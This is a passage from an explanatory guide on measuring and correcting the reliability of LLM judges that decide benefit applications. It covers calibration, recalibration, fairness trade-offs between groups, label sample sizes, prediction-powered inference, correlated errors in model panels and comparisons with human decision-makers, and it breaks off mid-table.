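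Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities by subtracting the squared error of its stated confidence from its reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that this can improve calibration without improving discrimination. Before the training, three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. A model learns only from the confidence levels it states during training, so these models rarely learned when low confidence would have been right. One trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

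Their remedy is to first show the model examples with a wide range of confidence values. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers get 30%. The average target is still 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). This extra step improved both calibration and discrimination under five training methods. So developers can fix part of the problem, but an office that rents a model usually can't retrain it.

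### Correcting the scores with labelled cases

The office can also keep the same model and prompt and correct the scores afterwards. This is called *recalibration*, and it works as follows:

1. The office divides its labelled cases at random into a fitting set and a test set. Neither contains cases that it used to choose the prompt.
2. It runs the judge on the fitting set and fits a curve that converts each score into a probability of qualifying.
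3. It applies the curve to the test set and compares the calibration table and Brier score before and after.
4. If the results improve, it uses the curve in the live system, and fits a new one whenever the model, the prompt or another part of the judge changes.

*Logistic recalibration*, also called Platt scaling, uses a curve with two adjustable numbers. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, it is

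corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)))

Software finds the *a* and *b* that make the labels in the fitting set most probable. A positive *b* raises every score, and an *a* between 0 and 1 pulls scores towards 50% when *b* is zero. For example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. *Temperature scaling* is a simpler version that keeps *b* at zero and adjusts only *a*.

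*Isotonic recalibration* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The software sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share who qualify falls as the score rises. Suppose four equally large groups score 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the shares who qualify are 30%, 50%, 40% and 90%. The software merges the two middle groups and assigns both a probability of 45%. This method can fit curves of many shapes, but it needs more labels and can fit chance patterns. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* describes an overfitted correction that gave different scores the same value, which destroyed the judge's ability to discriminate.

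In the calibration table above, the share who qualify rises from each band to the next, so isotonic recalibration would replace the average scores with 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 90%. All five are above the 20% threshold, so at these costs no score from the judge would justify a refusal, and the office would refuse nobody. Before the correction, it refused the lowest band. Its 30 wrongful refusals cost 120 and its 230 wrongful grants cost 230, for a total of 350. After the correction, it makes 300 wrongful grants and no wrongful refusals, for a total cost of 300.

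The correction has not made the judge any better at telling applicants apart. If an applicant who doesn't qualify scores 80 and one who does scores 70, any correction curve that always rises will leave them in the wrong order. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that such a correction leaves the AUC unchanged. It can help the office choose the right threshold, but the old scores could have produced the same verdicts with a different threshold. To rank applicants better, the office needs more information about them or a better judge.

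### Using a correction in another domain

A correction fitted on hardship grants may not work for disability benefits. In a September 2026 audit, Afrin and Shihab tested how well corrections transfer between eight types of task, including mathematics, coding and summarization. Thirteen judges stated the probability that a small model's answer was correct. The researchers fitted corrections on one type of task and tested them on another, making 1,176 transfers in total. The table covers the main 448, which used eight small models as judges. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

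| Correction | Labels come from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Logistic | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | Seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | The new task (16 labels) | −0.171 | 9% |
| Logistic | The new task (16 labels) | −0.136 | 12% |

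Correcting the scores with 16 labels from the new task worked better than using a correction from other tasks. But each correction from a single other task used only about 24 labels, so the poor results for logistic and isotonic recalibration may be partly due to too little data rather than the change of task.

These judges also started with an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer 50%. The best correction lowered the average only to about 0.243, so most of the improvement probably came from making extreme scores less extreme.

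Applying a correction fitted on another task was riskier for better judges. With four stronger open-weight models, logistic recalibration from another task worsened results in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model in the audit, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284. The same method with 16 labels from the new task improved the score to 0.180 and made no transfer worse.

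An office needs new labels even if the judge's scores look normal. Suppose two offices receive identical files, and the judge gives identical scores, but 25% of the applicants qualify in one office and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give both offices the same probability, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without labels or an assumption about how the domains are related.

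A better Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Afrin and Shihab fitted logistic corrections on other tasks and accepted only answers with a corrected score of at least 50%, the share they accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss from the decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The office should therefore also calculate the loss from its errors before and after a correction.

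### When a different share of applicants qualifies

A calibrated score can become wrong when the same judge moves to an office where fewer people qualify. Suppose a score of 60% is calibrated in the grant office, where 70% qualify, and a second office in which 40% qualify starts using the judge. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

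new odds = old odds × (odds of qualifying in the new office / odds of qualifying in the old office)

The old odds are 60/40 = 1.5. The odds of qualifying are 70/30 = 2.33 in the first office and 40/60 = 0.67 in the second. The new odds are therefore 1.5 × 0.67 / 2.33 = 0.43, or a probability of 30%. If the second office also wants to grant only when the probability is at least 60%, it needs a threshold of 84 on the old scale.

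This calculation assumes that applicants who qualify have similar files in both offices, and that applicants who don't qualify do too. The assumption would fail if fewer people qualified in the second office because its rules were stricter, since some files that show enough hardship to qualify in the first office would not be enough in the second.

In other cases the scores may not need correcting. Suppose the second office has the same rules but receives more weak applications, and a given file has the same chance of qualifying at either office. A score that correctly reflects each file is still correct, and cutting 60% to 30% would create an error. The share of applicants who qualify could be 40% whether or not the scores need correcting, so the office can't decide what to do from that figure alone.

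Afrin and Shihab tested a version of the odds correction that estimates the new share from unlabelled scores. It worked when they simulated a change that met the correction's assumption. When they applied it to transfers between real tasks, it made 49% of them worse and was the only method that raised the average Brier score. An office should therefore check such a correction against labels from the new caseload.

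### Calibration within groups

A judge can be calibrated overall but not for particular groups. Suppose 100 urban and 100 rural applicants all score 60, and 80 of the urban applicants and 40 of the rural ones qualify. Overall, 120 of the 200 qualify, or 60%, which matches the score. But the score is 20 points too low for urban applicants and 20 points too high for rural ones. The office can find this error only by making a separate calibration table for each group, with enough labels in each.

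*Multicalibration* extends this requirement to many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as rural applicants and rural applicants over 60. The average difference between labels and scores must be small for every group and band of scores. A typical method finds a group and band with a large error, shifts those scores and repeats until none remains. Each shift reduces the squared error, so the process eventually stops. In the example, changing the scores to 80 and 40 reduces the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20.

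Multicalibration uses information other than the score, so it can change the order of the cases, which a single rising curve cannot do. It can therefore make the judge more accurate. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applied it to an open-weight judge on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The largest group error fell by a median of about 64% for groups defined by the order of the answers, 60% for length and 46% for whether the judge's own model family had written an answer. The method found many of these errors without the researchers specifying the groups. When they did specify them, the error for length fell by roughly another third.

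Multicalibration is weaker for small groups because its guarantee permits larger errors in them and there are fewer labels for detecting those errors. The largest error for answer order was still 13.4% on a dataset with 709 comparisons, but 2.8% on one with 73,900. The method can also miss a group's errors if the information it uses does not reflect them. Because it fits the scores to the labels, it will also reproduce any prejudice in the labels.

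### Error rates that cannot all be equal

Even if a refusal is equally trustworthy in two groups, deserving applicants in one group may face a much higher risk of refusal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why. In the grant office's terms, it is

wrongful refusal rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here *b* is the share of applicants whose refusal would be justified. Precision is the share of refusals that are justified. The miss rate is the share of non-qualifying applicants who get a grant, and the wrongful refusal rate is the share of qualifying applicants the judge refuses.

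Suppose a refusal would be justified for 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The judge has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 30% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants who do not qualify | 1,000 | 400 |
| Justified refusals | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongful refusals | 175 | 70 |
| Precision | 700 of 875 (80%) | 280 of 350 (80%) |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 175 of 1,000 (17.5%) | 70 of 1,600 (4.4%) |

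Deserving applicants in group A are four times as likely to be refused as those in the other group. If the office lowered the refusal rate for deserving applicants in group A to 4.4% and kept the miss rates equal, precision in group A would rise to 94%, and refusals would no longer be equally likely to be correct in both groups.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be classed as high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk classification was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova shows that these findings can both be true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the White defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025)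 compares men and women in the COMPAS data. To make the tool's predictions equally reliable for both, the cut-off would have to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women on its ten-point scale. About 39% of the men who did not reoffend would then be classed as high-risk, compared with 9% of the women who did not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for qualifying applicants in both groups, and the same average score for non-qualifying applicants in both groups. To see the conflict, let *q* be the share of a group who qualify, *x* the average score of those who do, and *y* the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average must equal *q*:

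q × x + (1 − q) × y = q, so y = q / (1 − q) × (1 − x)

Half of the applicants in group A qualify, and 80% of those in group B do. If qualifying applicants' scores average 90% in both groups, non-qualifying applicants' scores average 10% in group A and 40% in group B.

All three conditions can hold only if the same share of each group qualifies or if the judge predicts every case perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a judge can come close to meeting all three only if the shares are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Chouldechova's equation for verdicts allows a third exception, in which every refusal is justified. The wrongful refusal rate is then zero in both groups, even if the judge grants many applications it should refuse.

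The results apply to any decision-maker. Kleinberg and colleagues say their theorem also holds for systems of human decision-makers, and *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) extends its analysis to people who follow structured rules. If the office replaced its judge with a caseworker or a statistical formula that had the same precision and miss rates, it would get the same 17.5% and 4.4%. Rewriting the prompt can't make all the rates equal, though it can change which ones are.

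But the theorems do not justify every gap between groups. Some gaps may come from biased labels, which can make one group appear to qualify less often than it does. A more accurate judge can also reduce the harm even when the groups really do qualify at different rates. If precision rose from 80% to 95% in both groups and the miss rate stayed at 30%, the wrongful refusal rates would fall to 3.7% and 0.9%.

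## How many labels are needed and what another model cannot supply

Counting errors, correcting scores and comparing groups all require reference labels, and each label takes an expert's time. The grant office therefore has to work out how many labels it needs and whether a second language model could replace some of them.

### Errors that should almost never happen

Suppose the office can accept some wrong verdicts but must almost never refuse a family that qualifies and has an eviction notice. It tests the judge on *n* such families, drawn at random, and finds no wrongful refusals. If the true rate of wrongful refusals were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 families and a rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that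 the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 families.

Even one error raises the number considerably.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

The office has to choose a row before it starts. If it began with 300 cases and kept adding more until the count looked good, it would approve bad judges more often than the 5% it intended.

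### Small groups and score bands

An error rate for the whole caseload is weak evidence of the error rate in a small group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the office needs about 15,000 random applications, or a year and a half of intake, to find 300 members. If the files show who belongs to the group, the panel can label only those 300. But the office still has to wait or use old files, because only 200 members apply each year.

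Calibration takes even more labels, because the office has to check each band of scores separately. To measure the share who qualify in one band to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.05²

where *p* is that share. The result is largest at 50%, where it is about 385 labels, and falls to about 140 at 90%. Five bands could therefore take up to 1,925 labels. For the group that makes up 2% of applicants, that is almost ten years of applications, even if its scores were spread evenly over the bands. The office can use wider bands or accept a larger margin of error, but no prompt can create more applicants.

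If the office changes its model, it can test the new judge on the same labeled files. The labels lose their value as a test if the office keeps using them to choose between prompts, or if the rules or the applicants change.

### What stratified sampling saves

In *stratified sampling*, the office divides its caseload into parts, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The judge in the earlier example is wrong on 7% of clear cases and 47% of close ones, which make up a fifth of the caseload, so its overall error rate is 15%. The table shows how precisely 1,000 labels would measure that overall rate.

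| Design | Clear cases | Close cases | Typical error of the estimate | Labels that would match the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 800 | about 200 | 1.13 points | 1,000 |
| Same shares as the caseload | 800 | 200 | 1.01 points | 800 |
| Extra close cases | 670 | 330 | 0.96 points | 725 |

Stratifying saves at most about a quarter of the labels here. It saves far more when the office wants a separate figure for a rare stratum, such as the group above, which needs 300 labels instead of 15,000.

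The office has to know each stratum's share of the caseload and weight the results accordingly. Without weighting, the extra close cases would raise the estimated error rate from 15% to about 20%. The office must also sample at random within every stratum, including those where the judge seems confident.

Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing which cases people should label in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*. The largest improvement over random sampling was a 41% gain in precision when measuring how well a judge's scores agreed with human ones. An office shouldn't plan its budget around this best case.

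### Correcting many model marks with a few labels

The office could also have a second model, which we will call the *checker*, mark each of the judge's verdicts as right or wrong. The checker can mark all 10,000 verdicts cheaply, but its marks may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of labels to correct them:

estimate = L + λ × (C_all − C_lab)

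Here *L* is the judge's accuracy on the labelled cases, *C_lab* is the share of those cases that the checker marks as right, and *C_all* is the share of unlabelled cases that it marks as right. The weight λ is 1 in the basic version.

Suppose the panel labels 500 random cases and finds that the judge is right on 84% of them. The checker marks 91% of those cases as right, so it is too generous, and it marks 92% of the other 9,500 as right. The one-point difference is evidence that the labelled sample was slightly harder than the rest, so we add it to the panel's figure and get 84 + (92 − 91) = 85%. This estimate is *unbiased* because the checker's generosity raises both of its percentages equally on average and so cancels out when we subtract them.

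The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the checker's marks and the correct ones. With the best choice of λ, the labels do the work of up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many.

| Correlation | Maximum gain | What 500 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 670 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2,630 |

These figures assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases. With 9,500 of them and a correlation of 0.7, the 500 labels are worth about 935. If the checker's marks vary as much as the correct ones, the basic version is worse than using the labels alone whenever the correlation is below 0.5, whereas using the best λ is never worse on average. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, a level it found equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many labels.

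The method also requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the caseload. If the panel labels only appeals, the correction will be right for appeals but may be wrong for other cases.

### Why a checker saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the checker is no more accurate than the model it checks, no unbiased method can save more than half of the labels. In their paper, the checker is called the judge. The theorem makes these assumptions:

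- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and so is each mark.
- The labelled cases are a random sample.
- The method treats the checker as a black box and does not model which kinds of cases it gets wrong.
- The checker's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers.

For a choice between grant and refusal, the checker can reach its own verdict on each application and mark the judge as wrong whenever they disagree. If both are 85% accurate, each makes 1,500 errors on 10,000 applications. In the best case, they never err on the same application, so the checker flags all 1,500 of the judge's errors. But the checker also flags the 1,500 applications that it got wrong and the judge got right, so even then half of its flags are false alarms.

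| Errors both models make | Judge's errors flagged | False alarms | Squared correlation | 500 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.41 | 850 |
| 225 (independent errors) | 1,275 | 1,275 | 0.33 | 745 |
| 750 | 750 | 750 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | none | 500 |

The general proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method can be more precise than prediction-powered inference with the best λ, so the gain can never exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²). They then look for the highest possible ρ² under the theorem's assumptions. It occurs when the checker catches every error and is exactly as accurate as the model it checks. If that shared accuracy is *x*, then

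ρ² = (2x − 1) / (2x)

This is 0.41 for an accuracy of 85%, as in the table, and approaches 0.5 as the accuracy approaches 100%. A squared correlation of 0.5 gives a gain of 2.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the gain in practice. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, it stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 checked the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, even when the checker was somewhat stronger than the model it checked. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's gain came close to 2 with some models but never reached it. Using the checker's probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks helped a little, but the gain stayed below 2 when the checker was weaker than the model it checked. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on which of the two models is better, not on how good they are.

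A better checker raises the maximum gain, from 2 to 4 if it makes half as many errors as the judge. But an office with a more accurate model would normally use it as the judge, and would then have no better model to check it. The exception is a task that is easier to check than to do. For example, finding the one document in a long file that proves a loss of income may be hard, but confirming that it does is easy.

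The theorem is about estimating a model's *average* performance. It doesn't limit how well a model can decide individual cases, and getting around it would not make any individual decision safer.

### High agreement does not rule out bias

Dorner and colleagues show that labels are needed even when the checker is known to be good. If a checker's marks are correct 90% of the time, its estimate of the judge's accuracy can still be 10 points too high or too low. When the office compares two judges, the errors can go in opposite directions, so without further assumptions it can trust the ranking only if the measured scores differ by more than 20 points.

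A checker model can even rank judges in reverse order. Suppose a checker is 80% accurate, and two candidate judges are right on every case that the checker gets right. One judge is 85% accurate and the other 95%. Per 100 cases, the better judge corrects 15 of the checker's 20 errors and the weaker judge corrects 5, but the checker marks every correction as a mistake. It therefore scores the 95% judge at 85% and the 85% judge at 95%. In practice, when Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU were used in place of the correct ones, the ranking of the top ten models changed substantially, although Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

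A checker can also agree with the truth often without showing which verdicts are right. If a judge is 90% accurate and a checker marks a random 90% of its verdicts as right, the marks are correct 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and their average matches the judge's accuracy, but they have zero correlation with whether each verdict is right. By contrast, in one simulation, a checker that was right only 60% of the time ranked the models almost perfectly because its errors were random. A checker's value depends on whether its errors vary with the model it is checking, and its agreement rate doesn't show this.

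### Setting limits on the checker's errors

The factor-of-two limit applies to unbiased methods, so an office could try to do better by accepting a small bias. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by limiting how often the checker can be wrong. Let θ be the judge's error rate, *t* the share of its errors that the checker flags, and *f* the share of its correct verdicts that the checker flags by mistake. Then

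share of verdicts flagged = f + (t − f) × θ

If the checker flags 20% of all verdicts, *t* is 80% and *f* is 10%, then θ is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 14.3%.

A few labels provide little information about *t*. If the panel labels 100 verdicts and finds 15 errors, the office has to estimate *t* from those 15. The method first uses the labelled cases to compute a range of plausible values for *t* and another for *f*. If the checker flagged 12 of the 15 errors, the range for *t* is about 64% to 88%, using a 75% interval as Shen and colleagues do. The method then finds the values of θ, *t* and *f* that make all the data most probable, while keeping *t* and *f* within their ranges. An office could also set the ranges from outside knowledge.

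In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimates by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. That is like having about 10% more labels. A version that divided the cases by the checker's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. An office should treat the 30% as the best case, because it came from this version and the models were small.

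Fixing *f* or *t* at a wrong value, or within wrong limits, can cause an error that more data may not remove. If the office fixed *f* at 10% when it was 12%, it would report an error rate of 14.3% instead of 11.8%, however many verdicts the checker marked. Getting *t* wrong by 2 points would change the result by only about 0.4 points. With fixed limits that are slightly wrong, the method can still be better when labels are few, but an office with many labels does better without fixed limits. Ranges computed from the labels avoid much of this problem because they narrow as labels accumulate.

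*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also offers a way to calculate how many human labels an evaluation needs when model ratings supplement them. But it supports replacing human raters with models only where the stakes are low and the thing being measured is well defined. For safety and mental health, it keeps expert ratings as the standard.

### Length bias or real quality

Some methods try to remove a bias without any labels. Suppose the office has money for a few extra awards, and the judge picks the recipients by comparing applications in pairs. The judge tends to prefer longer letters. The office could fit a statistical model that estimates both the quality of each application and the bonus the judge gives for length, then subtract the bonus.

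Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot support this correction. The judge's choices reveal only the apparent strength of each application:

apparent strength = quality + c × length

where *c* is the judge's bonus for length. In an invented example, length is 1 for a long letter and 0 for a short one, and the choices show that the long letter is 2 points stronger.

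| Explanation | Quality of the long letter | Quality of the short letter | Bonus for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long letter is better | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both effects contribute | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The judge just likes length | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three explanations predict the same verdict in every comparison. Adding more letters doesn't help, because raising the bonus by one point and lowering the quality of every long letter by one point leaves the predictions unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, in which every size of bonus fitted the data equally well to four decimal places. Using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

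Software still reports a single answer because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. When this is true, the correction can work well. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which five were completely correct and length was unrelated to quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the correction raised the share of those five ranked in the top five from 50% to 82%. Four other inexpensive judges gained between 20 and 27 points. Stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 ranked all five in the top five without it, although Xu and colleagues tested these two on only three sets each.

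When longer answers are better, correcting for length removes some of the credit they deserve. The correction lowered the share of the best responses found from 52% to 43% on a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and from 58% to 52% on a set of chatbot answers. An office that used it could penalize applicants who had explained their circumstances fully.

The missing information has to come from outside the comparisons. One source is pairs of letters with the same content, one short and one long, as in an invariance test. Their quality is the same, so any preference between them must come from length. But someone has to decide that the content is the same. Position bias is easier to measure, because the office can swap the order of two applications without changing either.

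The other source is labels. Xu and colleagues propose turning the correction on only if the corrected results agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected results do. With ten or more labels, this rule never turned on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so Xu and colleagues put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6%, rather than the 0.05% that the 3/n rule would give if the trials were independent. Their rule was also cautious, turning on a helpful correction only 59% of the time even with 40 labels.

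### Panels of models that share their mistakes

The office could replace the single checker with a panel of models and take the majority verdict. If three models are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if all three are wrong about the same 10% of cases and make their other errors independently, the majority is right only 89% of the time, even though each model is still 85% accurate. Adding similar models could not raise that above 90%, because voting reduces the variance that comes from the models' disagreements but can't correct a mistake they all make.

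Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

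effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An office would need labels to find out which judge is best, so a panel can still be useful to an office without labels. But agreement within the panel is weaker evidence of a right answer than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

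Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels, because people often disagreed about the items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Rewording the prompt left the number almost unchanged, at 2.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.9. Using only the best judge from each family also reduced it, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

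Other studies have found similar numbers with larger panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data, reports an average error correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. This panel beat all of its members, but in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, no panel was clearly better than its best member on any of seven datasets. When the model Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three stronger models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases.

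*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes when measured by right and wrong answers. The panel did somewhat better at reproducing how human opinion was divided, where it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. Li and colleagues also took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate judges that made different mistakes. This made the smaller panel's errors 25% to 56% more diverse, but raised its accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

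Many models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The same was true of 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

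Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. But if the grant office had another model reassess refused applicants, many of those wrongly refused would probably be refused again for the same reason.

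## Deciding what is good enough: human decision-makers, testing standards and law

With enough labels, the grant office can measure how often its judge is wrong, but it must decide separately how many errors to accept. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly refused 10.7% of the applicants who qualified. If the caseworkers it would replace wrongly refuse 20%, using the judge would mean about 650 fewer qualified families are refused each year, but if they wrongly refuse 5%, about 400 more would be refused.

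### How much people disagree

The cleanest way to measure human consistency is to have several people judge the same case independently. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Kappa was about 0.33. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with about 10% of its submissions, the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

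In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report a similar test at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same invented customers. The median difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average premium, whereas executives had expected about 10%. For example, one underwriter might set a premium of $9,500 and another $16,700. The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented criminal cases. They unanimously favored imposing a prison term in only three.

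Records of real decisions can show disagreement too, though less directly, because each official sees different people. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The court assigned cases roughly at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

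Disagreement also puts a lower limit on error. If every paper had one correct decision, one of the two NeurIPS committees was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least half of 26%, or 13%. It could be much higher, because both committees may have been wrong about some of the papers they agreed on.

The grant office can run the same test by having two caseworkers decide the same files separately. It should then compare the caseworkers and the LLM judge with the panel's labels on one set of files, since either could look better by getting easier cases. This may take many labels. For example, if the judge is right on 85% of files, the caseworkers are right on 82%, and only one of them is right on 20%, the office would need about 1,700 files for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

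### Tests of models against professionals

Some of the strongest results in favour of models come from law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The model applied precedent correctly. The sympathetic portrayal, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not the model.

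In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using an experiment on 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran found no invented law or logical errors in the model's reasons.

However, the study used one accident with a few details changed, and running the model many times on one dispute is weak evidence of how it would do on a hundred different ones. The study also counts any departure from the law as an error, although a judge may depart from it on purpose. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes Posner and Saran's earlier study as calling this a strength, because human judges can set a rule aside when it would lead to a bad outcome. The grant office probably doesn't want that freedom for an entitlement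 under written rules, but it might for a fund that exists to help people the rules have missed.

On tasks without a clear rule, people can still do much better than models. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (*EuroExec*, 2026) had 47 business experts write 413 problems based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Two experts graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. The best of six models, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the problems. On a subset of 33, human experts solved 92.4%, and graders ranked the human answer above every model's in 74% of the rankings.

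The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The authors had to rewrite each problem until an older model failed at least 40% of its checklist, so the set leaves out problems that models find easy. The experts who wrote the 33 human answers had also written the checklists for those problems, so they knew what the graders would look for. But this doesn't explain why the graders preferred the human answers. The graders also often disagreed. When two of them ranked the same answers, Kendall's tau was only 0.34.

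The model came out ahead where the law gave a definite answer and behind where the answer depended on professional judgment. A grant scheme may contain both kinds of case, so an office can't rely on a comparison from another field.

### One shared error or many separate ones

If a family's grant depends on which caseworker opens the file, the scheme treats equal cases unequally. The main argument that a consistent model would be fairer is that it would remove this element of chance. Kahneman and colleagues add that random errors do not cancel out for the people affected.

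The argument assumes that the model is consistent, but many judges in the earlier tests were not. Even a judge that passes those tests is consistent only until the office replaces it with a newer version, which may be much stricter, as Guo found. An applicant's result could then depend on the date of the application instead of on which caseworker handles it.

The usual reply is that a model repeats the same error in every office that uses it, while different people make partly different mistakes. Suppose 20 offices each receive 100 applications a year from seasonal workers, and any decision-maker has a 15% chance of misreading the rule on seasonal contracts and refusing them all.

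| | A different caseworker in each office | One model in all 20 offices |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful refusals | 300 | 300 |
| Chance that nobody is wrongly refused | 4% | 85% |
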